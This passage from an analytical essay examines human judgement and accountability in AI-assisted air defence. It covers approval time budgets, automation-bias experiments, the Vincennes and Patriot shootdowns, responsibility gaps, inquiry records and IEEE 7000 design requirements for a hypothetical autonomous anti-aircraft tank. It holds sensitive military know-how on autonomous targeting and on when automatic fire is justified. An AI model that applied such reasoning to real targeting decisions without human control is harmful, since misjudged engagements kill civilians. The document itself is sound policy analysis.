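| Missile at 1 km/s, seen at 40 km | 5 km away | 10 s | 2 s |
| Missile at 1 km/s, seen at 60 km | At the target | 35 s | 7 s |
| Missile at 1.7 km/s, seen at 40 km | At the target | None (1.5 s too late) | None |
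| Drone at 0.14 km/s, seen at 40 km | At the target | 261 s | 52 s |

The missile at 1.7 kilometres per second is flying at about Mach 5 near the ground, the speed at which weapons start to be called hypersonic. Even instant approval would come too late to stop it. *Intent at Hypersonic Velocity* (Chierici, 2025) calls for a person to confirm that the software has identified a target correctly, except in extreme cases of point defence, the protection of one small place such as a ship. The table supports that exception but not one for air defence as a whole, since an officer facing five drones has almost a minute for each.

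Fast tracks may also need less judgement about their identity. An airliner flies at about 250 metres a second, so a properly working radar should prevent anyone from mistaking it for something moving at 1,700. Chierici makes a similar point about the distinctive data that hypersonic weapons produce. The track could still be false, however. The Patriot interceptor that killed an F/A-18 pilot in 2003 was launched at a ballistic missile that did not exist. Chierici suggests that software should be biased towards inaction in ambiguous cases, which is harder to accept in air defence than in planned strikes because holding fire can also lead to deaths.

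Better equipment and procedures can give the officer more time. For a missile travelling at 1 kilometre per second, each extra kilometre of detection distance adds a second. If the crew can destroy its own interceptor in flight, the officer can launch after 15 seconds of thought and keep checking for up to 15 more, at the risk of wasting an interceptor. The officer can also spend more of the time on doubtful tracks. Wood and Rebera describe judgement as a finite resource. If four of the five tracks are clearly missiles, approving them as a group in 3 seconds leaves 12 for the doubtful one. This works only if the software correctly identifies the doubtful track, and an overconfident classifier may present all five as certain.

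### Can limits set beforehand count as the judgement?

When there is too little time to judge each shot, people can judge in advance which shots the system may take. Boardman and McNeish accept that this may be the only feasible kind of control for point defence, for systems cut off from communication, or when there are more systems than people can supervise. Commanders would choose the place, the period, the permitted behaviour and the criteria for aborting. They would also have to anticipate moral and legal problems.

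A commander who spends an hour choosing limits may exercise much more judgement than an officer who approves a launch in three seconds. For example, the commander might permit automatic fire for two hours at anything that falls towards the base faster than 800 metres a second, if two radars detect it. The speed limit excludes airliners and nearly all other crewed aircraft, even if a classifier mislabels them, and the second radar gives some protection against false tracks. With these limits, the commander can predict fairly well what the system will shoot at.

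A commander has much less control if the permission to fire covers everything the software classifies as a missile. In 2003, few Patriot battery commanders can have known that the system's category of anti-radiation missiles was broad enough to include a returning Tornado jet.

A general permission that was sound when given can also become outdated as the facts change. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the original approval lets the drones search for them one by one. Similarly, an air defence commander might approve fire at a group of hostile drones, and friendly drones might then return through the same airspace.

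Limits set beforehand can therefore count as human judgement if the person setting them can foresee what they will permit, if they expire, and if somebody watches for changes that make them unsafe. The legal duty to call off an attack when a target proves to be civilian also supports this monitoring, because somebody has to notice the new information and act on it. With such limits, the officer on watch no longer has to judge every missile. The officer's main task is to check whether conditions in the air still match the commander's assumptions, and there may be minutes to do that even when there are only seconds to respond to each missile.

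### Experiments on accepting and rejecting advice

People may use advice badly even when they have enough time. Automation bias leads them to accept a machine's advice when other evidence should raise doubt. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because a machine gave it.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for automation bias and aversion to AI in a 2022 survey experiment, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed 9,000 adults from the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Britain, China and Russia, with only city dwellers in the Chinese and Russian samples. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, then received advice and could change their answer. People with the least background in AI leaned slightly towards aversion. Automation bias was strongest among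 those with a little background and levelled off among those with the most.

The study measured participants' background in AI mainly by their familiarity with it and experience of using it. Factual knowledge made up only a fifth of the score, and only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The study therefore cannot show how real experts behave, but it suggests that a short introduction to AI could make new operators trust it too much.

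For *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated an earlier experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. After five practice rounds, each person classified ten aircraft by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each, and in the harder rounds one feature was hidden. Participants were told that the advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and that this adviser had either been tested extensively or was still being tested. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

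In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice in an estimated 8.3 percent of trials and the public in 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 for the public, do not overlap.

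Cadets also paid more attention than the public to whether the adviser had been extensively tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when it had been and in 4.6 percent when it had not, whereas for the public the two figures were almost the same. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets.

Military education may explain the cadets' better results, but the experiment could not establish that. The cadets were volunteers from one academy, took the test three years later than the public and earned a small course credit for it. They were also better at the task. In practice they got 77 percent correct, while the public got 52 percent, little better than guessing. Practice scores did not explain the difference in results in the statistical analysis, but the public could barely do the task and so had little reason to prefer their own answers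 to the machine's.

The figures for algorithm aversion are less convincing. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. They say they analysed only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. However, the cadet analysis contains 516 trials, and there would have been only about 524 easier rounds with AI advice in total (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions). Random advice should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of those. The 44.4 percent therefore seems to include many cadets who kept a correct answer that the AI had agreed with, which is not aversion.

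Air defence operators may also be more susceptible to automation bias than these experiments suggest. Participants chose an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator usually sees the software's label from the start. The advice was also wrong about half the time, which gave attentive participants reason to distrust it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A battery's software might be right for months before it makes a serious mistake. The experiment also did not cover errors of omission, in which a person misses a danger because the system raised no alarm.

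Better software can be worth having even if it makes people less vigilant. Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 recommendations and its operators catch 80 percent of them, so 20 get through. A new version makes ten mistakes in the same number of recommendations, but its operators have relaxed and catch only 20 percent, so eight get through. The new version is safer overall, but its operators prevent two mistakes instead of 80, so the force can no longer claim that human approval is a major safeguard.

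### USS Vincennes

Human judgement made matters worse on 3 July 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's statements with the data that Aegis, the ship's radar and combat system, recorded.

According to those recordings, the aircraft was climbing at an ordinary speed for an airliner and transmitting a civilian code. Yet crew members reported that it was descending and speeding up as it approached. One sailor had also reported a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but the recordings contained no such code from the airliner. The investigators thought that the sailor's equipment had probably still been querying the airport the airliner had left, and had picked up a reply from a military aircraft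 there.

Once crew members believed that an F-14 was attacking, they unconsciously distorted later information to fit that belief, a process the inquiry called "scenario fulfillment". The ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats, and the approaching aircraft did not answer radio warnings. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The inquiry concluded that he might have held fire if he had relied only on the data from Aegis.

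The inquiry found that Aegis had the right height, speed and code, but that the crew had to work out what they meant. Kahn and colleagues go further than this, writing that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected its output. The crew misread data under stress more than they refused a machine's advice, so the case is weak evidence of algorithm aversion.

This case is strong evidence that time and independent information are not enough for sound judgement. The crew had over 70 times as long as the officer with 3 seconds per missile, and accurate data was available throughout. One person suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The display made the error easier to make because the crew had to compare successive height readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended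 better displays after reviewing the inquiry. Software that announced "climbing, civilian code" and flagged the conflict with the crew's reports might have saved the airliner.

### Has automation already hollowed out human control?

International relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that human control in air defence has often become meaningless. They examined 28 air defence systems and several disasters, including the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns. As armed forces automated detection, tracking and target selection, operators went from doing these tasks to supervising the machines that did them. To supervise properly, a person must understand how the system selects targets, know what is happening outside and have time to question the machine. Bode and Watts find operators often lacked one or more of these.

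They also argue that governments introduced each piece of automation for practical reasons and with little public debate. Over the decades, a small human role came to seem normal, and therefore "appropriate", before diplomats had agreed on what human control should mean. On this view, a government that honestly promises to keep its existing level of human judgement could be committing to very little.

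Recent American policy gives some support to the second part of the argument. According to NDTV, the revised targeting doctrine anticipates that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The month this became public, the Pentagon's chief AI officer promised to keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision". The two statements are compatible only if people can exercise that judgement well before a weapon is fired, or if keeping it "at the center" requires little of them.

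The evidence from disasters is less conclusive. Investigators study engagements that went wrong, and nobody publishes a comparable list of cases in which an operator stopped a bad recommendation. The disasters therefore show that human supervision can fail, but not how often it does. The Vincennes is also an imperfect example for the argument, since its crew had time and correct data.

One reply to Bode and Watts is that people make terrible mistakes without automation. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes authorising fire as an American platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to enemy fighters closing in. His men fired at the wrong location, and two American soldiers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped him, but he opposes letting AI make the decision in ground combat.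 He is more open to autonomous weapons at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace. However, airspace is not always so orderly. Flight 655 was in a recognised air corridor, and several mistaken shootdowns since then involved returning friendly aircraft.

Human error alone does not show that the machine makes fewer mistakes. To find out, a force would need to compare how often crews hit the wrong aircraft with and without the software, under similar conditions.

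A stronger reply is that careful approval can let more missiles reach the people being defended. Suppose an officer needs 10 seconds to judge each of the five missiles in the time budget above. The 15 seconds available are enough to judge only one. If an interceptor has a 70 percent chance of success and the other four missiles get no interceptor, an average of 4.3 of the five get through. Automatic fire at all five would reduce that average to 1.5. Anyone who insists on careful approval of every shot has to accept the additional 2.8 missiles, which could kill many people.

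This calculation justifies automatic fire during a heavy missile attack, but not when friendly flights far outnumber missiles, as they did over Iraq in 2003. Bode and Watts are right to worry that permission to fire automatically, first given as an emergency measure, could become routine.

Better displays and training could also restore some of the judgement that automation has displaced. After the Vincennes disaster, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which developed a prototype display that showed an officer the evidence for and against each explanation of a track. This is much more useful for catching an error than a single label. The results from West Point suggest that training may help too. But even an excellent display takes time to read, so it could have helped the captain of the Vincennes, who had more than three minutes, far more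 than it could help an officer who has three seconds for each missile.

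## Who answers for a wrong engagement

After a wrong engagement, the officer who approved it is the easiest person to blame. Blaming that officer may be unfair if they had only three seconds to decide and the screen was misleading. It may also excuse people whose decisions months earlier made the mistake likely.

### Five people and one airliner

Suppose a missile battery protects an airbase near a busy air route, with orders to fire only at aircraft it has identified as hostile. A trained model scores every track, and the software labels a track "hostile" once its score reaches a threshold. One evening an airliner with 150 people aboard and a failed transponder leaves its route to avoid a storm. The model scores it at 92 percent, so the software labels it hostile. The operator, who has 30 seconds to decide, accepts the label and fires, killing everyone aboard.

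| Person | What this person knew | What this person could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training data included few airliners that were off their routes with no transponder reply | Collected more such data |
| Tester | The software labelled 1 airliner in 200,000 hostile at a threshold of 95 percent, and 1 in 20,000 at 90 percent | Advised against the lower threshold |
| Officer who set the threshold | A drone had slipped through at 95 percent; the officer then chose 90 after reading only a summary of the test report | Kept the threshold at 95, which would have left the airliner "unknown" |
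| Commander | The line to civilian air traffic control had been dead since morning | Ordered the battery to hold fire near the air route until the line worked |
| Operator | The label, score, speed and height, but not the test results or the new threshold | Used some of the 30 seconds to check the camera |

If any one of the five had acted differently, the passengers might have lived. Their shares of the blame do not have to add up to 100 percent. If the camera clearly showed an airliner and the operator did not look, the operator is more to blame, but that does not reduce the blame on the officer who skipped the test report.

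### What "responsible" can mean

Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame. It depends on what people knew or should have found out, and on what they could control. The officer who lowered the threshold is probably the most blameworthy, because the report describing the danger was available and the officer had time to read it.

Legal liability can be criminal or civil. War crimes prosecutions generally require intent or recklessness, so an operator who honestly and reasonably mistook an airliner for an attacking aircraft has probably committed no crime. Civil courts can order compensation without finding a crime, and some product liability laws apply even when the manufacturer is not at fault. However, American military contractors have a strong defence if they followed the government's specifications and disclosed the dangers they knew about.

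Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they had effective control over those subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine does not apply if the operator committed no crime, and software cannot commit one. Commanders may still have to answer for their own decisions, such as keeping the battery active without a line to air traffic control.

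A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is guilty. It must stop any wrongful conduct, repair the harm and, where appropriate, give assurances that it will not happen again. In 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for destroying Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, although investigators had not identified the crew that fired. States sometimes pay without accepting liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to give $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655. State responsibility is the most promising route to compensation for bereaved families, but it gives individual officers little reason to check how a system performed in testing.

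### The argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which, it is argued, no person can fairly answer because a machine shaped the decision. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the general argument about machines that learn, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a version of it to war. Together their arguments run roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
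2. Nobody has that much control over a learning system, or can foresee well enough what it will do.
3. So nobody is responsible for the harm it causes.
4. A just war requires that somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
5. So armed forces should not use such systems.

Matthias argues for the first three steps but thinks giving up learning machines is unrealistic. Sparrow adds the last two. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, points out that this argument is an objection in principle, unlike worries that the weapons will spread or that states will abuse them.

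Matthias supports the second step by comparing learning machines with ordinary ones. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by describing in a manual what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the results when the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for flaws. A learning machine upsets this arrangement because it changes after it leaves the factory. One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that adapts to traffic in the building and one day strands an executive for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted that, and nobody in the building chose it. Neural networks add to the difficulty because nobody can tell by inspecting them what they have learned or failed to learn.

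Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks who should be put on trial. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could choose wrong targets, and they cannot control a system that learns from experience. An officer can be held responsible for artillery shells that land off target, but the more the machine chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander in the same way. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the victims, because nobody answers for their deaths, or to an officer who is blamed for something he or she could not control.

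### Does the argument apply to decision support?

Sparrow accepts that human approval avoids the problem in the short to medium term, but doubts that it solves it completely. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer labels other aircraft as friend or foe, and asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the labels are wrong. The operator in the airliner case is in much the same position.

The operator has little control if 30 seconds is too short to find anything that contradicts the label. Other people had more control. The commander could decide whether the battery would operate at all, and whether a label alone was enough to justify firing. Matthias's lift also keeps learning while it runs, whereas an armed force can freeze a model before fielding it, so that the tester can examine exactly the model the crew will use. If the model retrains itself at the battery, last year's tests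 were of a different version, and the argument for a responsibility gap becomes much stronger.

Foresight is the weaker part of the premise. Suppose 200 airliners pass the battery each day for 90 days, or 18,000 in all. By the tester's figures, a threshold of 95 percent would produce an average of 0.09 false "hostile" labels on airliners, with about a 9 percent chance of at least one. A threshold of 90 percent would raise the average to 0.9 and the chance to about 59 percent. The officer who lowered the threshold could have known that at least one false label was more likely than not, even though nobody could have known which airliner the software would mislabel. We blame drivers who speed past a school on the same basis, whether or not they foresaw which child would step into the road.

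The officer might reply that operators were supposed to catch such errors. If they catch nine in ten, the chance of shooting down at least one airliner at the lower threshold is again about 9 percent. That reply is valid only if someone had measured what share of errors operators catch and 9 percent was an acceptable risk.

Matthias discusses a decision-support system that looks for lung cancer cells. Its designers made it classify doubtful cells as cancerous, because a false alarm is less dangerous than a missed cancer. He concludes that they cannot justly be blamed for false alarms if they made the system's limits known. A similar argument is harder to make in air defence, where a false alarm can kill a planeload of people. Matthias dismisses the obvious remedy, having an expert check each result and take responsibility for it, because the system is meant for places that have no expert.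 An air defence battery does have trained people, but they often lack the time to check each result.

Some blameless accidents would remain. Even with good data, thorough tests and a cautious threshold, a new combination of weather and radar interference could fool everyone. Perhaps nobody would then deserve blame, and Matthias observes that society commonly treats such cases as accidents and shares the loss. Sparrow also allows for accidents, since he objects only to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible. Decision support with a fixed, tested model does not seem to fit that description.

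### Replies to the argument

One approach is to share responsibility along the chain, so that the developer answers for the data, the tester for the report, and so on. This fits the airliner case well, but several small, defensible decisions can together lead to disaster. The developer disclosed the gap in the data, the tester reported the error rates, and the commander had asked somebody to repair the line. Each could say, with some justification, that the others were supposed to deal with the rest. Sharing responsibility works only if somebody also has the job of checking how the decisions combine. *Case Studies*, a British discussion exercise, asks whether the commander or the AI's developers are responsible after flawed advice leads to civilian deaths. That choice is too narrow because it leaves out the tester and whoever set the threshold.

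Other critics deny that there is a responsibility gap. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* contends that the argument rests on an incoherent idea of a weapon that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. If the software makes no real decisions, the decisions to trace are those of the people who built and deployed it. I think this is right about the label on the airliner, but it does not settle whether any of those people could have foreseen the result. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues more moderately that autonomous systems need not create a gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* notes that the law has long had doctrines for holding people responsible when they do harm by directing others.

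*A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski, 2023) describes and criticises a proposal by the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard. They propose that forces use an autonomous weapon only if someone knowingly and willingly accepts responsibility in advance for what it does, including what nobody could predict. They call this a "moral gambit". That person must understand the system well, people must be able to interpret its workings, and an organisation must audit its use and repair the harm from mistakes.

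In the airliner case, the proposal would have required somebody to sign for the 59 percent figure before the battery was switched on, which would probably have made the figure harder to overlook. However, acceptance has to be voluntary, and a junior operator ordered to take a shift has not volunteered. Taddeo and Blanchard also limit the gambit to non-lethal weapons, since nobody may gamble with other people's lives. That limit would exclude even a battery that shoots only at uncrewed drones if it can mistake an airliner for one.

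Chomanski doubts that armed forces would enforce such promises. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. An investigation found no violation of the law, and the defence secretary accepted two commanders' recommendation to punish nobody. Chomanski also cites an Amnesty International report on Afghanistan, which found that American military justice relies largely on soldiers' own accounts and lets commanders decide whether a case goes to trial. This is good evidence that institutions may choose not to hold people to account, but it doesn't show that nobody was responsible. Chomanski accepts that people can still blame themselves, or be blamed by outsiders, when their institution does nothing.

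### When the operator takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has the opposite worry, that the human operator of an automated system may be blamed for a failure despite having had only limited control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the operator may absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

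At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room did not directly display the reactor's water level, so the operators had to infer it from a different tank, which was full. Managers had also put up with a troublesome pipe for weeks. In the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall. The pilots made errors, but the controls did not let either of them feel what the other was doing, and the manufacturer already knew that the sensors could ice up.

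Elish's most useful point for air defence is that certification can put the blame for a failed handover on the pilot. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so officially only the pilot can have failed. A defence ministry could easily repeat this mistake by approving identification software on the assumption that an operator will check every label. Every wrong label the operator accepts would then count as operator error, however little time there was to check it.

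Operators do not always take the blame when an automated system fails. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. Investigators and the press blamed the machine, partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, and they concern public perceptions more than court judgments, so they do not show how often operators are unfairly blamed.

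Blaming the operator in the airliner case would be unfair if nothing on the screen contradicted the label, if 30 seconds was too short to check the camera, or if the force punished operators who held fire. It would also be unfair for the commander to blame the operator for accepting the label at once after training the crew to do so. Blame would be fair if the camera showed an airliner and the operator had the time and knowledge to check it but didn't bother.

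A fair system also has to examine decisions not to fire, because people who answer only for wrong shots will hold fire too often. In *Trust in the Machine*, Montgomery (2019) imagines an American destroyer whose captain has followed normal peacetime practice and set its defences to require an operator's permission. Supersonic missiles hit the ship before the crew can respond. An inquiry that blamed the operator for being slow would overlook the Navy practice that made a fast response impossible.

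### What inquiries have done

Inquiries into shootdowns have not consistently blamed the crews. American investigators cleared the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, and the inquiry into the Vincennes recommended no disciplinary action. By contrast, an Iranian military court sentenced ten people in 2023 after Iran's forces destroyed the Ukrainian airliner in 2020. The commander of the missile battery received the longest sentence, and relatives of the dead complained that senior officials had escaped punishment.

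The Gettysburg inquiry, which mainly blamed the captain, comes closest to Elish's description. But a ship's captain has far more authority than a console operator, and this one had enough information to hold fire, so he was probably to blame. Whoever let the ship operate with faulty equipment was probably to blame too.

The Tornado shootdown is the more worrying precedent for AI. Clearing the crew was reasonable, but no engineer or official appears to have faced public consequences for Patriot's overly broad classification criteria. Stopping at the crew was a mistake because it left an accountability gap that had nothing to do with machine learning.

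### The records an inquiry needs

Investigators can assign blame fairly only if they can reconstruct who knew what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that this gets harder as systems become more complex. Assaad and Hepworth (2025) therefore define responsible AI in terms of actions that people can trace throughout the system's life, with humans making the decisions. For the airliner, that would require at least the following records.

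| Record | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Sensor data and the state of each communication link | Whether the battery had any evidence that the aircraft was civilian |
| The label, score and any warnings, with times | What the software recommended and how long the operator had |
| A recording of the screen | What the operator could actually see |
| The model version and its test report | Whether the tester had examined the same model |
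| The threshold and other settings, with the name of whoever approved each change and the reason | Who made it possible for a score of 92 to count as "hostile" |
| Orders in force and the operator's actions | Whether the operator checked anything, and what the commander had allowed |

Systems need to record what the software recommended separately from what the operator's screen showed, because the software may compute a warning that the operator never sees. Investigators could check the Vincennes crew's statements against recorded data, but the published accounts of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown do not make clear whether anyone decided to fire.

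With the original data and the exact model version, investigators can also rerun the engagement and change one thing at a time. If adding a transponder reply cuts the airliner's score from 92 to 15 percent, the missing reply was decisive. Such a test often shows which precaution would have helped, though it does not explain the model's inner workings.

Incomplete records can create a crumple zone. If the software logs the operator's approval to the millisecond but not who lowered the threshold, the evidence will implicate only the operator. Forces should also keep records of engagements that went well. If these show that the operator had accepted the last 400 labels in an average of four seconds each, the commander should have known that approval had become a formality. Someone outside the unit's chain of command needs access to all these records, given Amnesty's finding that commanders decide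 which cases go forward.

### Responsibility over a system's whole life

Recent work tries to spread human control, and responsibility with it, over the whole life of a system. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, groups practices for doing this under eight themes, including the ability to intervene at every stage, continued testing, accountability, and feedback between users and developers that carries on after deployment. In the airliner case, if another battery had seen the same model mislabel an off-route airliner a month earlier, a working channel to the developer might have prevented the crash, and whoever failed to set one up would share the blame. *The UK's AI Principles* also calls for clearly defined lines of human control, accountability and risk ownership throughout a system's use. A long list of responsible people can make it easier for each to blame another,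 so any such scheme needs to name who is responsible for particular decisions.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, instead concentrates responsibility in one role. He compares an opaque AI system to a military dog. A dog's handler cannot see into its mind but knows from long experience when it is likely to misbehave, and answers for the decision to let it off the leash. Wood wants AI systems to have similar "handlers", who would help train the system, try to trick or break it, refuse to use it when conditions looked wrong, and help investigate and repair it afterwards.

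The proposal is better than just naming an operator because it requires the experience that would make it fair to hold that person responsible. An operator who had spent weeks trying to fool the model might well have learned to distrust its output on airliners with failed transponders. Wood also recognises that AI systems differ from dogs in important ways, including that networked systems can spread one mistake across many weapons.

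The comparison is harder to apply to a missile battery. Crews rotate, and one model may serve dozens of batteries, so most operators could not take part in training it. A software update can also change the model's behaviour overnight, making much of a handler's experience out of date. Calling operators handlers also doesn't give them any control. For the operator in the airliner case to answer fairly for the system as a handler, the force would have had to provide the test results, announce the new threshold, allow time to practise with it, and give the operator authority to take the software out of use.

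## Turning ethical concerns into design requirements

An operator will probably have test results, practice time and authority to switch the software off only if somebody asked for them before engineers settled the design. A defence ministry that tells a contractor to "respect human dignity" gives the engineers nothing they can build or test. The most developed method for turning such phrases into testable requirements is IEEE 7000-2021, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC adopted it in 2022. Its supporters call the approach value-based engineering.

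IEEE 7000 prescribes a process, and teams that follow it are not supposed to start from a ready-made list of values. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) illustrates the reason with an informal comparison from a student exercise on a system for tracking older customers inside a fashion shop. Students who had first read a list of accepted values named privacy as the main ethical issue. Others, who had no list but talked to customers in the shop, found that the customers cared most about getting help quickly. Similarly, an air defence team that starts with "transparency" and "fairness" may never consider where the wreckage lands. Sarah Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, so the article is a more reliable source on how the method should work than on how well it works.

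### From a tank to a ranked list of values

In the published air defence example, *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"* (Hofstetter and Verbovszky, 2023) applies the standard to a hypothetical "Smart Gepard", an uncrewed anti-aircraft tank run by AI. The original Gepard is a retired German tank with a crew of three.

The team first decides what counts as the system. It might be only the AI software, but if the tank uses its own radar, the radar belongs in the analysis too. If the tank gets its tracks from a network, the team must also examine whoever supplies them. The context then determines who is affected. A demonstration vehicle on a test range mainly concerns auditors, procurement officials and parliament, while a Gepard fighting in Ukraine would affect soldiers, civilians and opposing governments.

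A "value lead", a new kind of specialist, guides the work. This person needs to know moral philosophy, the relevant law and how engineers develop systems. The value lead collects and sorts people's concerns and moderates the discussion, and is supposed to hold back personal opinions. The value lead shares responsibility for ethics with managers, who have to provide time and money; stakeholders, who check that the written values match what they said; and engineers, who work out how to build what the requirements describe.

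Stakeholders and the project team then answer three questions, each from a different ethical theory. The utilitarian question is what benefits and harms would follow if the system were widely used. The virtue ethics question is what long-term effect it would have on the character of the people it affects. The duty ethics question is which principles the team members consider so important that they want society to keep them. If the local culture has another ethical tradition, the team can add a question based on it.

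For the Gepard, the utilitarian question draws attention to the crew, who would no longer be in the tank when it was shot at. The character question raises the worry that an officer far from the fighting might become careless about killing. The duty question can lead to the demand that a person authorise every shot. Real exercises produce much longer lists. In three civilian case studies that Spiekermann and Winkler cite, participants named an average of 16 to 19 values each. Students examining a Viennese telemedicine company's platform found 54 ways it could harm something people valued and 63 ways it could help.

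The value lead groups the answers under core values, which people want for their own sake, and "value qualities", the particular forms a core value takes in this system. The officers in the German study connected human dignity with mercy, the protection of tank crews and the ability to tell targets apart, among other things. The team also consults the law and philosophical literature to find qualities that nobody mentioned.

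Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the groups by seven criteria. These include whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society, whether the organisation would be using people merely as a means, and whether its leaders can personally accept responsibility for the ranking. Hofstetter and Verbovszky add that the ranking should reflect the manufacturer's mission and economic interests. This is realistic, but it lets the company selling a weapon influence how much weight is given to the safety of bystanders.

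The standard does not treat core values as things to trade off against each other, but this is hard to maintain for the Gepard. If its radio link to the officer fails, it either fires without authorisation or stops defending the people it protects. Ranking the values can establish which comes first, but not how much protection to give up for a little more human control.

### From human dignity to a button

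An ethical value requirement turns a value into a testable demand on the system or on the organisation that runs it, preferably with a threshold. In the Gepard example, "human dignity" is the core value and "human authorisation of fire" is the quality. Hofstetter and Verbovszky derive three requirements from this quality. The software must display the probability that the target is legitimate (for example, 98.9 percent), show a countdown of the seconds during which firing would still be useful, and provide a button with which a person hands the target over to the AI.

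The team next looks for threats, meaning anything that could prevent the system from meeting a requirement, and chooses a control for each. In the table, the controls for the countdown come from Hofstetter and Verbovszky. The other entries are illustrative examples in the same form.

| Requirement | Possible threat | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Display the probability that the target is legitimate | The software meets a type of drone that was not in its training data | An "unknown type" warning in place of a percentage |
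| Show how long firing would still be useful | The calculation works only on data the developers already had | Tests on new data, and publication of the test data |
| Provide a button for authorisation | The officer presses it out of habit | Wrong recommendations planted in exercises, with a record of how many the officer refuses |

For ordinary risks, such as too few tests, the value lead estimates how likely each threat is and gives more weight to controls against the greater risks. Hofstetter and Verbovszky exclude an error in the 98.9 percent figure from this ranking because it directly threatens a core value. Such an error requires a separate technology assessment, and the developers must take precautions as early as possible. Spiekermann and Winkler describe a similar process for high risks, in which the team analyses the possible damage in depth and documents any remaining risk.

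A "value register" uses a numbered chain to link each core value to its qualities, requirements, threats and controls. An investigator could use the register to find out why the Gepard has a countdown and who wanted one. If the finished system causes an unexpected harm, the team can add that harm to the register and repeat the analysis.

It is less clear whose dignity the button protects. Most of the Gepard's targets would now be drones with nobody aboard, so the people with something at stake are those on the ground who could be hit by wreckage, anyone in an aircraft that the software mistakes for a drone, and the officer, who should not be reduced to a part of the machine. The three requirements benefit the officer most. Protecting people on the ground would need another requirement, such as a map of where the wreckage would fall.

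### What "98.9 percent" must mean

A displayed score of 98.9 percent is trustworthy only if it is calibrated, and even then about one in 91 targets with that score is not legitimate. An officer who approved 100 such targets would have a 67 percent chance of approving at least one illegitimate target.

Even a correct average can mislead. Suppose the software gives this score to 1,000 tracks, 985 over open country and 15 near an airport. The score is wrong once over open country and ten times near the airport. It is therefore right 98.9 percent of the time overall, but wrong for two out of three tracks near the airport. The requirement should therefore specify the conditions in which the figure has to hold, including the mix of hostile and friendly aircraft.

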